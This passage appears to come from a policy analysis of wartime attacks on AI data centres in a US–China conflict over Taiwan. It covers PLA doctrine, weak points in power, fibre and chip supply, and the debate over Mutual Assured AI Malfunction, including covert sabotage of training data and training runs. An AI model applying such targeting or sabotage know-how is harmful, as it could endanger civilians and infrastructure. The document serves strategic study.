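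Some useful training is already much quicker than building a frontier model. If the PLA fielded an unfamiliar decoy, American engineers might need to retrain an existing model on a few thousand new images. The U.S. Intelligence Community notes that both sides in Ukraine have devised new measures and countermeasures within weeks. Computers that do this kind of retraining could therefore matter even in a short war. They need not be in the largest clusters, so a planner who targeted the biggest buildings could miss them.

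The ranking reverses if Beijing fears that the United States is about to gain a decisive lead in AI. An attack would then aim to prevent years of American dominance, so it could be worthwhile even if its effects came after the war over Taiwan had ended. A training cluster could become the first choice, because it is hard to replace and produces the models that Beijing fears. This reasoning is close to that behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and would also apply in peacetime.

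Even with that motive, China might achieve little by destroying one cluster. Several U.S. companies train frontier models, and their researchers, methods and existing models would survive. China would have to damage many sites, or repeat the attacks for years, to do more than delay them. The U.S. Intelligence Community reports that China aims to overtake the United States as the leader in AI by 2030, but that aim isn't evidence that China believes the race is nearly lost.

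### Intelligence before the war

An attack on computing systems would begin with gathering intelligence, perhaps years before the fighting. Thorne and Haver find that PLA textbooks treat reconnaissance of enemy networks as a constant activity, in peacetime as well as in war. Ye Zheng, the first head of an information warfare research office at the Academy of Military Sciences, wanted China's network forces to be permanently mobilised.

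Lin (2026) explains in *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that an intruder who stays inside a network can learn how it is built, who uses it, when its administrators work and how they restore it after a failure. Lin, who runs an American technology company, describes this as preparing targets as well as spying, and lists cloud services among the routes that Chinese hackers try. Inside a cloud company, such an intruder could learn which buildings run military software and where that work moves if one of them fails.

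American agencies have found Chinese intruders in power, transport and telephone networks. Statecraft & Strategy's *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026) treats those intrusions as a move from espionage towards the ability to do strategic damage. The same access can serve both purposes, so a defender who finds an intruder may not know which is intended.

### Cyber and electronic attack at the opening

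PLA textbooks call for attacks on information systems early in a campaign. Thorne and Haver report that the 2006 textbook makes "information dominance" a precondition for controlling the air and the sea. In a landing, the PLA would attack communications, navigation, early-warning and missile-defence systems as well as the enemy's decision centres. In a blockade, it would also break into networks, steal intelligence, plant viruses and try to paralyse command systems. This list is old, but the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Cyber Playbook for the Indo-Pacific* reports that the 2020 strategy textbook also recommends paralysing an enemy's networks at the outset.

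The US Department of Defense expects China's first cyber targets to include American military command, communications and intelligence systems, and the logistics that move and supply US forces. It also expects attacks on civilian targets of political or economic importance. A military inference site would fit in the first group and a large commercial AI service in the second, although the department names neither.

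Jamming would probably start at about the same time. China has many jammers and lasers that can disrupt satellites without destroying them, and the department thinks China could use them with little warning. The U.S. Intelligence Community expects disruptive attacks on satellite services to become normal in crises. If so, jamming the links between a headquarters and a distant data centre would be one of the less provocative ways to cut the headquarters off from AI.

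Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the best available test of an opening like this. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Google counted more destructive cyberattacks on Ukraine in the first four months of 2022 than in the previous eight years. Russia still failed to paralyse Ukraine's command systems, partly because Western technology companies responded quickly. Those companies would presumably try to protect American military software too, and they could move it between their own data centres.

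An attacker also has a limited number of ways into a network, and using one tends to reveal it, which lets the defender close it. This gives the PLA a reason to save its best access for the nodes whose loss would matter most in the first days of the war, which again favours targeting inference facilities over training facilities.

### Missiles within the theatre

Missiles can do damage that software engineers cannot quickly repair. The ranges in the table come from the department's list of China's conventional weapons. Measuring distances on a map shows which places are within reach.

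| Weapon | Range | Examples of places within reach |
|---|---|---|
| DF-17 and DF-21 missiles | 1,500–2,000 km | Taiwan, Okinawa, Tokyo |
| DF-26 missile | 3,000–4,000 km | Guam, Singapore, Johor |
| H-6 bomber with land-attack missiles | 4,000–5,500 km, including the flight | Northern Australia |
| DF-27 missile | 5,000–8,000 km | Hawaii, Alaska, Sydney, the north-western United States |

Because of the DF-27, distance no longer fully protects American data centres. But the missile would be an odd choice for attacking one, because the department classes it as intercontinental and American officers who saw it approaching could not be sure its warhead was conventional.

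The department's figure of 2,800–3,700 km for effective strikes is much lower than the DF-27's range, largely because the PLA must find distant targets and pass their positions to its launchers. This limits attacks on ships and aircraft, which move. A data centre's address may be on its owner's website, so the PLA could aim at one well beyond the distance at which it could reliably hit a ship, though it would still have to know that the building mattered.

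The PLA would also need its missiles for other targets. The department expects a bombardment of Taiwan to concentrate on air bases, radars, missile sites, space facilities and communications. The landing campaign in the 2006 textbook has a similar target list, which includes runways and harbours but not data centres. A missile fired at a server hall could not be used against a runway from which aircraft could attack the invasion fleet the same day. Data centres outside headquarters would probably have to wait until the PLA had dealt with more urgent targets.

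### Power and cables

Attacks on power and cables could come before missile strikes. Hackers could disrupt a power grid in the first hours of a war, and ships could cut undersea cables as a blockade began. China has already been probing Taiwan's grid, according to FDD's *China Wants To Switch Off Taiwan’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which summarises a report by Taiwan's National Security Bureau.

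Vogt and Kollars point out that data centres rely on local supplies of electricity and water and on data links, all of which an enemy can attack. They also note that most have generators and batteries, so a power cut does not stop them at once. Suppose that a site has fuel for two days. A one-day blackout does no harm, but a week-long one stops the site unless tankers can reach it. The Department of Defense thinks that Chinese cyberattacks could disrupt a natural gas pipeline in the continental United States for days to weeks. One campus planned in Utah would draw its gas from a dedicated pipeline, which would make that pipeline an obvious weak point. (The department does not connect the two.)

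The amount of power involved affects how an attacker would do this, and one figure in the Modern War Institute article is badly wrong. The article says a training cluster with more than 100,000 chips needs 150,000 megawatts, or 1.5 megawatts per chip. That is as much power as about 15 of the server racks the article describes, and each rack holds many chips. The total would also exceed the 100 gigawatts of growth in global data centre demand that the article forecasts by 2030. The sentence after the 150,000-megawatt figure puts the demand of a future training run at up to one gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts.

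The correct figure is about a thousand times lower. An AI chip needs roughly one to two kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. At 1.5 kilowatts each, 100,000 chips need 150 megawatts, so the article probably has megawatts where it should have kilowatts. The article's own comparison for ordinary data centres implies that 150 megawatts could supply 110,000 to 150,000 American homes. A cluster of this size therefore needs as much electricity as a city rather than a large country, and its power may come through a few substations. Disabling those would be much easier than the wrong figure implies.

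Cutting power to a data centre also cuts it for everyone else on the same lines. In Taiwan that might suit the PLA, if it were attempting something like urban collapse warfare. In Japan it would mean that an attack on a data centre was also an attack on a city. Cutting cables raises a similar problem because they carry the traffic of many countries, including some that Beijing would like to keep neutral. It is also uncertain how much this would damage military AI, because a headquarters with its own servers could keep working without the cable.

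### What US intelligence expects at home

The U.S. Intelligence Community's 2026 assessment has one sentence on how a war over Taiwan would affect infrastructure in the United States. If Washington intervened, it would probably face "significant but recoverable disruptions to its transportation sector from Chinese cyber attacks". The sentence does not mention data centres. According to a separate passage, China can position itself inside American infrastructure in advance and carry out disruptive or destructive attacks.

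*What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (The National Interest, 2026) argues that the assessment understates cyber risks and China's strategy towards Taiwan. The previous year's assessment described broader aims. According to Lin's summary, it said that if Beijing thought a major conflict was imminent, it might consider attacking infrastructure and military assets to slow American decisions, cause social chaos and interfere with the movement of forces. The change in wording could reflect new intelligence or only a shorter document, and the public text does not show which.

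Even a "recoverable" disruption can still matter. If a port closes for ten days, the ships that should have left on the second day may arrive after the landing. Lin expects China to aim for this kind of "selective paralysis" in a crisis rather than general destruction.

Transport is a sensible target by the doctrine's standards because trains, ports and fuel depots determine how soon American forces can reach the western Pacific, and they are hard to replace within days. An attack on a commercial data centre would usually have a less certain effect on when those forces arrive. But a data centre running the software that schedules the trains and ships would deserve a high place on a Chinese target list, whether or not the software used AI.

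## How China would protect its own computing systems

System destruction warfare works only if the attacker's own networks survive long enough to carry it out, a condition Wuthnow includes in a slide on the theory of victory. A PLA planner who intends to cut off an enemy's headquarters has to expect the enemy to try the same. To allow for this, the information confrontation system described in PLA textbooks has one branch for attack and another for defence.

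The PLA must protect command and reconnaissance systems that already exist in peacetime and only take on extra people and equipment later. An enemy could spend years studying these systems before a war.

### What the Iran war taught about command

The clearest recent Chinese writing on surviving attacks is about the Iran war. On 12 April 2026 Tian Kaiyuan and Wang Jianfei, of the War Research Institute at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, published an analysis that Tye Graham summarises in Breaking Defense. They described the war as a shift from forces fighting forces to "systems competition". They also wrote about "systems guerrilla warfare", in which a weaker side uses cheap attacks to wear down the networks that advanced weapons depend on. For defence, they advised distributing command and preparing backup decision nodes.

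Tian and Wang's institute is close to the Central Military Commission, which gives their views some weight, but Graham does not name the outlet that published them. Their analysis also implies a risk for China, because if Iran could wear down American networks cheaply, Taiwan could try the same against the PLA.

Iran changed how it commanded its forces after the American and Israeli attack of 28 February, which killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. According to the Shanghai magazine Xinmin Weekly (2026), Iran's military leaders set the overall mission and then let front-line units choose their own tactics and when to counterattack. The magazine reports that the scholar Sun Degang called this "mosaic-style" decentralisation. The United States and Israel then faced many small decision centres, so destroying the top of the command system no longer stopped the rest.

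Iran had worked on this approach for two decades. According to Small Wars Journal's *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (2026), it took effect only after the earlier 12-Day War with Israel exposed how vulnerable Iran's central command was. The PLA has not fought a recent war that could reveal a similar gap between its doctrine and its practice.

Dispersed units still need to communicate. In the Financial Times' *Military briefing* (2026), Robert Tollast of RUSI suggested that Iranian missile crews might be using field telephones or messengers, and mentioned reports of a military fibre-optic network.

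Dispersed command would probably protect China's ability to retaliate better than its ability to land an army on Taiwan. A missile crew with a list of fixed targets can fire without talking to anyone, but an invasion needs aircraft, ships and missiles to arrive in the right order, and local commanders cannot arrange that if each acts on their own judgement.

### The protective measures

**Dispersed and backup command posts** prevent a single strike from ending central control. For AI, they have a price in chips. Suppose that each of ten headquarters needs 100 chips on a normal day and 300 in a crisis, and that no more than three have a crisis at once. One shared data centre would need 1,600 chips: 300 for each of the three and 100 for each of the other seven. Ten separate server rooms, each ready for its own crisis, would need 3,000. The shared site saves less if the crises coincide, as they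 might during a landing, but dispersal still uses more of something that China is short of. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

**Alternative routes for data** are the idea behind kill webs, which PLA commentators were recommending before the war. Like backup control centres, these routes help only if they fail independently. Two fibre-optic cables from different companies may run through the same tunnel or exchange, where one explosion or power cut would disable both.

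**Local operation after contact is lost** goes further than a backup because it is meant for cases where no route works. Graham reports that Chinese technical studies have examined how local nodes can keep commanding after losing a central post. A node that depends on AI would need its own copy of the model and computers to run it. It could continue labelling what its own sensors detect, but its model and information would gradually become outdated as the enemy moved and changed its methods.

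**Repair** is easiest for software. The PLA's guidance on restoring a network from a saved state works well when a hacker has wiped a server, as long as the saved copy is stored elsewhere, but it can't restore burned chips. Recovery time after a fire depends on spare equipment, and therefore partly on what China can buy or manufacture.

**Deception** is harder with a data centre than with a missile launcher, because a large building with cooling equipment and heavy power lines cannot easily pass for something else. The defender can still hide what runs inside it, and move military work often enough that an attacker's information goes out of date. Chinese researchers have doubts about AI that relies on old or false information, which gives China a reason to give an enemy both kinds.

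China could also put its most important systems underground or defend them against missiles and drones. In *Chinese Lessons from the US-Israel-Iran War in 2026*, Kumar (2026) thinks the survival of Iran's hardened sites has reinforced Beijing's interest in depth, redundancy, concealment and underground construction. Kumar is an outside analyst, and the article does not discuss data centres. In 2026, PLA researchers who studied earlier fighting involving Iran pointed to air defence's limited coverage, high production costs and shortages of interceptors. Batteries assigned to data centres would also be unavailable to protect air bases or ports. Writers linked to the PLA Air Force want cheaper sensors and interceptors, and want critical nodes spread across the defensive network.

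### Where China put its data centres, and why

China's civilian computing base has some features that could help it survive an attack. In February 2022 the government launched "Eastern Data, Western Compute", a programme to process data from the crowded east in the poorer west. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), an analysis for an Estonian think tank, describes a network of eight hubs and ten clusters of data centres. Three hubs are in the east, around Beijing, the Yangtze delta and the Pearl River delta. The other five are in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu, Guizhou and the Chengdu–Chongqing area, all more than 1,000 km from the Taiwan Strait.

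The official reasons for moving computing west are economic. The region has plentiful renewable power, and its lower temperatures reduce the cost of cooling. The programme was also meant to bring business to poorer provinces. Hanso groups it with three earlier projects that moved water, electricity and gas across the country.

In April 2026 the Communist Party's Politburo made the national computing network one of "six networks" to be given priority in planning and construction. A feature by the state news agency Xinhua in Guiyang Daily (2026) compares the computing network to the national water and power grids. The network's layout now includes three more areas for coordinating computing with electricity supply. By the end of March, China had two and a half times as much AI computing capacity as a year earlier, and a national platform for monitoring and dispatching computing work had connected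 about 70 per cent of that capacity.

The Xinhua feature justifies the programme by growth, cost and demand from companies. It comes closest to mentioning wartime survival when it cites Xi's remark that digital infrastructure should be "secure and controllable", which could as easily refer to hacking or foreign suppliers as to missiles. Officials may have had unpublished military motives, but a programme designed mainly to survive an attack would presumably have spread its sites more widely instead of clustering them.

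Infrastructure built to save money can be useful in a war, but it can also create new weaknesses. The wartime effects in the table are inferences.

| Feature | Published reason | Likely effect in a war |
|---|---|---|
| Western sites | Cheap renewable power and cool weather | Farther from the coast, but dependent on long fibre routes |
| National dispatch platform | Matching idle chips with customers | Can help move work away from a damaged site, but becomes a shared weak point |
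| Dedicated power lines | Cheap, clean and steady electricity | Less dependence on the public grid, but only a few lines to cut |
| More direct links between hubs (planned) | Faster movement of data | More alternative routes |
| Fuller use of existing chips | Lower costs | Less spare capacity |

The last row matters because a network can shift work to idle machines when others fail. Hanso reports that in 2025 the Beijing Information and Telecommunication Association put rack use at only 34 to 41 per cent in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters. If ten equal clusters all run at 40 per cent of capacity and two fail, the other eight can take over their work and still run at only 50 per cent. If all ten run at 90 per cent, the remaining eight can't take over all the work, because it would fill nine clusters.

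China's overbuilding therefore gave it some accidental protection, but the government is now trying to put the spare capacity to use. A manager at the network's core node in Zhengzhou told Xinhua that better scheduling had raised use of the whole network's resources from under 50 per cent to full load. Demand is also growing. In March 2026 Chinese AI services processed over 140 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) a day, more than 1,000 times as many as two years earlier. The 2025 figures for rack use may already be out of date, and they overstated the spare capacity, since an unused rack may contain no chips.

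### Mobilising companies

A shortage of computing power would hurt the PLA less if the state could switch off civilian computing. China's leaders have been preparing for a "national total war" that would draw on the whole economy, according to the Pentagon's latest report on China, as summarised in Task & Purpose's *Inside China’s plans for ‘national total war,’ according to the Pentagon*. Despite the name, such a war could have a limited political aim. The PLA expects it to include blockades and comprehensive sanctions, partly because of what happened to Russia after 2022. Reforms announced in July 2024 were meant to improve the mobilisation system and bring in more support from local governments and civilian industries.

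The state already has a strong position in data centres. Chinese analysts whom Hanso cites think state-owned businesses are probably the leading stakeholders in the western programme, because they are the country's main data centre and network providers. Three state telecommunications companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, are among its largest investors. In a war the government could order them to reserve machines for the PLA, send engineers to damaged sites or move chips from one company to another. (These are guesses about how it would use its powers, not published plans.)

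China's policy of "military-civil fusion" links civilian technology to military needs. Descamps (2026) writes in *Open by Design, Exposed by Default* that the policy creates legal routes to civilian capabilities but does not mean that data pass to the military automatically. Legal power also does not guarantee the military quick access to civilian data centres, because someone would still have to choose the centres, check their staff and separate secret work from that of other customers.

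The machines may not be compatible either. The Beijing association found that western data centres ran different operating systems and that many applications did not work on them. Schedulers sometimes sent jobs meant for graphics processors, the usual chips for AI, to sites that had only ordinary processors, and some tasks could not run at all. The dispatch platform has improved matters since then. At a data centre near Chengdu, Xinhua reporters watched staff immediately find capacity for a technology company's urgent training job. A headquarters could request capacity in much the same way in wartime, although connecting a data centre to the platform does not make its chips suitable for every job.

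The PLA regularly trains with civilian vehicle ferries, which could make up for its shortage of landing ships, but there is no comparable public evidence that it has practised moving military AI into commercial data centres. Hanso suggests that the western programme's computing power might support joint operations on the battlefield, and a highlighted line in the paper states that it already does. But the paper's examples are all civilian, including a system in Changsha that checks the hygiene of street stalls selling rice noodles and a city government's use of DeepSeek's language model. The military claim is based on a general article about how armed forces could use generative AI.

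### Concentration, power and fibre

Moving data centres inland made them harder to reach but also put many of them close together. By the end of 2024 Guizhou province reported 55 exaflops of computing power (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second), and the Shaoguan, Horinger and Qingyang clusters reported about 50 each. The four figures add up to 206 exaflops, or 77 per cent of the national total of 268 that officials gave for September 2024.

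The true share was probably lower. A chip performs more calculations per second at low precision than at high precision. The national total uses the higher-precision measure, while most of the local figures don't specify one. Competition for investment also gave local governments a reason to report the higher number. The figures show that a few places matter a great deal, but not how much China would lose if one of them failed.

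A cluster also spans many buildings. Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, contains sites belonging to Huawei, three state telecommunications companies and several large banks. An attacker would have to damage many of these buildings or attack something they share.

The electricity supply is one possible target. In 2025, China's computing centres used nearly twice as much electricity as the Three Gorges dam generates in a year. Near Zhongwei, on the edge of the Tengger Desert, four dedicated lines carry power from a 500-megawatt solar plant to a computing park. The lines would be a more obvious target than the panels, which cover too wide an area to destroy easily. The solar plant produces nothing at night, so the park must then rely on storage or another supply.

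Data centres in western China also depend on fibre links to the east. Data from Qingyang, in Gansu, travel west to Lanzhou, then south-east to Xi'an, and then on to customers in the east. Unless another route has enough capacity, a failure in Lanzhou or Xi'an could cut off an undamaged cluster in Qingyang. Many western data centres mainly store data, so eastern companies might lose access to their records as well as to computing power.

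The cost of long-distance lines discourages companies from keeping extra ones. Renting a private line of one gigabit per second costs about 160,000 yuan (roughly $22,000) a month, and such charges can make up three-quarters of the total cost of a computing task. A line of that speed also limits how much data anyone could rescue after an attack. A one-terabyte model would take a little over two hours to send, but a petabyte of records (1,000 terabytes) would take 93 days, or more than nine days on a line ten times faster. A headquarters that wants to keep using its data after losing a site must therefore copy most of it beforehand.

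The dispatch platform could be another shared weakness. If it were disabled, the data centres could continue with the work they had, but it would be harder to move work when one of them failed. An attacker would therefore gain most by disrupting the platform and a large cluster together. There is no public information on how far the platform has backups.

### Chips that are hard to replace

Damage to a Chinese AI data centre could last longer than damage to an American one because China cannot easily replace advanced chips. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) reports that Huawei was expected to produce only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and puts their combined computing capacity at less than 1 per cent of what its American competitors produce. If an attack destroyed 100,000 of these chips, replacing them would take about seven weeks of Huawei's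 entire output. If the attack destroyed the same number of more powerful American chips, replacing them would take longer.

China is trying to reduce this dependence. The government has told data centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and the Zhengzhou node runs tens of thousands of domestic chips. Officials have reportedly told AI companies to use Chinese chips for inference, while considering whether to allow imports of Nvidia's H200 for advanced research. If companies do this, the chips used for everyday requests will be easier to replace, and the scarcest chips will be in the clusters that train new models.

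Some of the American chip models the PLA requested were subject to US export controls, according to Bresnick. The procurement records contain no indication that American companies supplied the chips directly, and Bresnick thinks third-party distributors probably did. The records do not show how many of the chips arrived.

The PLA also depends on American chips indirectly, through DeepSeek, which trains its models on them and appears repeatedly in the procurement documents. PLA units could keep using a finished model even if the cluster that trained it were lost, which makes this dependence less fragile.

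The effect of the shortage also depends on the task. Bresnick notes that recognising objects in images often does not require advanced chips, whereas combining reports from many sensors and running large language models do. A loss that crippled a theatre headquarters' planning software might have little effect on a coastal battery that uses AI to identify ships.

China cannot protect some of the computing power its companies use, because it is abroad. ByteDance and Alibaba train models on advanced American chips in data centres in other countries. In a war over Taiwan, the US government could try to end that access without damaging the data centres, by pressing the host governments or chip suppliers. If that worked, the companies would have to compete for chips in China just as the PLA's needs were rising.

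China's chip stockpiles are the main uncertainty. The Pentagon reports that China has been storing chips to get around its shortage, but their number and location are not public. Chips spread among several warehouses would shorten repairs considerably, but any kept beside the cluster they were meant to supply could be destroyed along with it.

### What this means for planning against sabotage

The ranking of American facilities also applies to China's. In a short war, China would most need to protect the servers that its headquarters use to fight. Training clusters would matter more in a long war, or against the kind of peacetime sabotage that some American proposals envisage, because a chip shortage would then have time to take effect.

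China would probably gain more from giving its data centres separate power lines and fibre routes and keeping some machines idle than from adding buildings. Keeping machines idle conflicts with the government's wish to use every chip, so officials in Beijing would have to decide how much efficiency to give up.

Insiders could do as much damage as missiles. Kumar writes that Beijing thinks infiltration of Iran's leadership made the attacks on it possible, and that PLA Daily warned about internal vulnerabilities and sabotage. China is expected to respond with more of the anti-corruption and loyalty campaigns already under way in the PLA. Those campaigns would not cover most technicians in commercial data centres. If China moved military work there, it would have to vet the technicians, their employers and their suppliers.

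Public documents do not show which Chinese civilian sites do military work, or where that work would go if one of them failed. The PLA may keep its most important systems on its own networks and use the civilian hubs only for research or storage, or not use them.

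## How Beijing would interpret and answer sabotage of its AI infrastructure

No known PLA text discusses how China should respond if an enemy sabotaged its most advanced AI projects during a war. Analysts have to infer the likely response from PLA teaching on how wars start and how to limit them, and from what Chinese officials and commentators have written about similar cases. American writers have been more explicit in publications that Beijing can read.

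### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Its premise is that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, might quickly design weapons that no rival could resist. According to the paper, rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the prospect of sabotage will discourage states from trying.

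The paper arranges sabotage in steps of increasing severity. A state would begin by spying. It could then use insiders to tamper with a rival's training data, or hackers to spoil a training run so subtly that the finished model merely seems disappointing. If that failed, it could openly attack cooling systems or nearby power plants. The highest steps are physical strikes on data centres, which the paper describes as probably unnecessary, and threats against targets unrelated to AI. The paper also recommends that countries build their largest data centres far from cities, so that an attack would harm fewer people. China's western hubs already fit this advice, though the published reasons for them are economic.

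Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), both at the Center for AI Safety, replied to several objections from critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They name an "intelligence recursion" as the clearest trigger for sabotage. In a recursion, AI systems do AI research without human researchers, which could turn a small lead into a very large one. David Abecassis had objected that this might take only days or weeks, too fast for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years.

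Another objection, made in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), is that MAIM depends on states observing one another's progress, which is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that this would be true of any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a state that gives up its project loses it for certain. If sabotage works 80 per cent of the time (an illustrative figure), a state that carries on still has a 20 per cent chance of success. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such a state must also spend heavily on protection, which slows its research and reveals its intentions. They also think that repeated, escalating sabotage could push the state towards less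 dangerous methods, even if it never abandons the project.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI deterrence is unlike nuclear deterrence, partly because they doubt that a state could reliably identify its attacker or retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM requires neither, because its purpose is to stop a project before it succeeds, not to punish an attack. They compare it to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme.

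That reply may be enough if the only aim is to stop a project, but it doesn't settle how the victim will react. If Beijing could not identify the saboteur, it would still have to decide what had happened, and during a Taiwan crisis it would suspect the United States first. Hendrycks and Khoja also want early sabotage to communicate growing alarm, but if the sabotage were covert and a training run failed for no obvious reason, Beijing would not get that message unless someone explained the failure.

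The comparison with Iran would not reassure Beijing either. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and, eight months later, joined Israel in a much larger war that began with the killing of Iran's supreme leader. A Chinese planner could reasonably conclude that limited preventive attacks come before general ones.

Under MAIM, China's preparations for a Taiwan war could also count as evidence against it. In Hendrycks and Khoja's view, a rival that protects its AI projects while refusing transparency and negotiation confirms its belligerent intentions. But in any war, China would want the measures that protect data centres from sabotage, such as separate power lines and spare sites. By contrast, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper, want the United States to make its own AI industry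 more resilient, partly to deter conflict. If Washington followed this advice while treating Chinese resilience as a threat, Beijing would notice the inconsistency.

### The CNAS report and its Chinese readers

The second proposal came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that advises on China policy. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, wrote CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026. It is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. Stokes asks how AGI would affect US–China competition, assuming that it is imminent or already exists rather than predicting when it will arrive.

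In the report's summary, Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, and that it is not the guiding aim of China's AI community as it is in Silicon Valley. Stokes makes nine recommendations, including talks with China about AI and an exercise to explore under what conditions and how Washington might intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI.

An exercise of this kind need not involve armed forces. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of exercises that RAND has run on AGI crises. Participants receive an invented crisis, and someone playing the National Security Advisor leads them through what it means for the United States. Such an exercise could just as well persuade officials that intervention is a bad idea.

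The body of the report goes further than the recommendation. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that Stokes discusses sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack and suggests that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes also considers military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI. In *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, the French technology site Developpez.com quotes the report as calling one option, apparently strikes, the most dangerous and most likely to lead to war.

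On 3 September, Stokes told an online event that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. Chinese coverage began the next day. The nationalist news site Guancha ran *"The Height of Recklessness"* (2026), which the portal china.com republished. The headline said the think tank "proposes" military strikes, but the text was more accurate, saying that the report publicly discusses strikes and that a think tank's report is not US policy. A video from the Shanghai broadcaster Kankan News (2026) also presented strikes as the think tank's proposal.

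The Chinese stories therefore presented an option as a recommendation, but they did not invent the option. Futurism, the American site that published Wilkins's article, used a headline almost as strong. In Taiwan, 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026) gave a fuller account, covering the proposed exercise, the diplomatic channels and the official AI talks that Washington and Beijing were then preparing.

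The most forceful response came from Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of the party-run newspaper Global Times who still has a large online following. In *If the US Strikes Chinese Data Centres, China Should Hit Targets on Its Soil* (2026), Hu wrote that China should treat a US strike on its data centres as a declaration of war. He said it should first hit American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, and also targets in the United States, perhaps with a conventionally armed intercontinental missile. Hu thinks Washington might attack if it judged that China would not strike back, so he argues that China has to make the consequences clear beforehand.

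Hu wrote as a private citizen and retired journalist, and noted that officials on both sides avoid such hypotheticals in public. The column is good evidence of what a prominent nationalist can publish in China, but much weaker evidence of what the Central Military Commission would order. It also concerns military strikes, so it doesn't establish whether Hu would want the same response to a cyberattack that ruined a training run.

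Five days later, in *The Americans Are Really Desperate* (2026), Hu linked the CNAS report to that week's American accusations that Chinese companies had copied US models, and to a speech by Michael Ellis, the deputy director of the CIA. Ellis had described private Chinese companies in AI, chips and biotechnology as legitimate targets for espionage. Hu presented espionage and sabotage as parts of a single American campaign to stay ahead by any means. After Ellis's speech, a Chinese security officer who found covert American software inside an AI company could interpret it as espionage or as something worse, such as sabotage.

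### Why sabotage could look like the start of a war

PLA textbooks call for attacks on an enemy's information systems early in a campaign, and PLA writers expect the United States to fight in much the same way. If a Chinese computing centre suddenly failed during a crisis, an officer trained on these books could easily conclude that the war had begun and more attacks were coming. Washington might only want to delay a Chinese AI model, but it would still be using the methods that the officer associates with an opening attack.

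Beijing is already willing to describe an intrusion as preparation for an attack, even when nothing has been damaged. At a press conference on 27 August 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian raised an earlier accusation that the US National Security Agency had broken into China's National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time. According to Legal Daily (2026), Lin described this as preparation for large-scale sabotage. The statement was official, but it was also partly a counter-accusation, because Lin was answering American accusations of Chinese hacking.

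The doctrine also gives Beijing reasons to interpret sabotage as a limited attack. A cluster that trains future models would be an odd first target for an enemy planning a short war, because its loss would hardly affect the fighting. A PLA analyst who knew this might ask why the Americans had not attacked headquarters, radars or military communications instead. A lack of other preparations would also suggest a limited attack, since an enemy about to fight would probably be moving aircraft, loading ships and warning its citizens to leave Taiwan.

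Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on timing. (The numbers are an illustration.) Suppose that a Chinese analyst puts the chance of an imminent American attack at 1 per cent in a calm month and 20 per cent in a crisis. Suppose also that the United States would sabotage a training cluster 10 per cent of the time if it were about to start a war, and 2 per cent of the time if it were not. After the sabotage, the chance that war is coming is, in the calm month:

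(0.01 × 0.10) ÷ (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 0.05

and in the crisis:

(0.20 × 0.10) ÷ (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.02) = 0.56

The same event can leave war unlikely in one month and more likely than not in another. The target also matters. A war is much more likely to begin with an attack on a PLA command network than with one on AI infrastructure, so suppose that the two figures for a command network are 60 per cent and 1 per cent.

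| Situation | Chance of war before the sabotage | After sabotage of a training cluster | After sabotage of a command network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm month | 1% | 5% | 38% |
| Crisis | 20% | 56% | 94% |

The analyst would learn a lot by waiting. Suppose that an attacker starting a war would leave two quiet days after the first attack only 10 per cent of the time, while an attacker with a limited aim would do so 90 per cent of the time. Two quiet days after the attack on the training cluster would then lower the crisis figure from 56 per cent to 12 per cent, lower than before the sabotage.

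But system destruction warfare makes waiting risky, because if the first reading was right, American attacks might do the most damage to China's command system during those two days. PLA officers therefore have a professional reason to act before the best evidence arrives, while party leaders have a reason to wait for it because they have more to lose from an unnecessary war.

A private message from Washington might help, but probably not much. An American president could tell Xi that the sabotage concerned one AI project and had nothing to do with Taiwan, but a president about to start a war would have reason to say the same thing. Keeping ships in port or calling off a deployment would be more convincing, because it would make an attack harder.

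China would also have to accept that the sabotage was aimed at a dangerous AI project. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the MAIM argument into separate claims about what governments would expect and do. Supporters of MAIM assume that both sides will see a race to superintelligence as a threat to survival, which would make sabotage understandable, if unwelcome. If AGI is less central to China's AI policy, as CNAS reports, officials in Beijing may see the sabotage as an attack on an ordinary commercial data centre. A claim of self-defence would then sound like an excuse for holding China back, which is how Hu interprets American policy.

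### Active defence and the "first shot"

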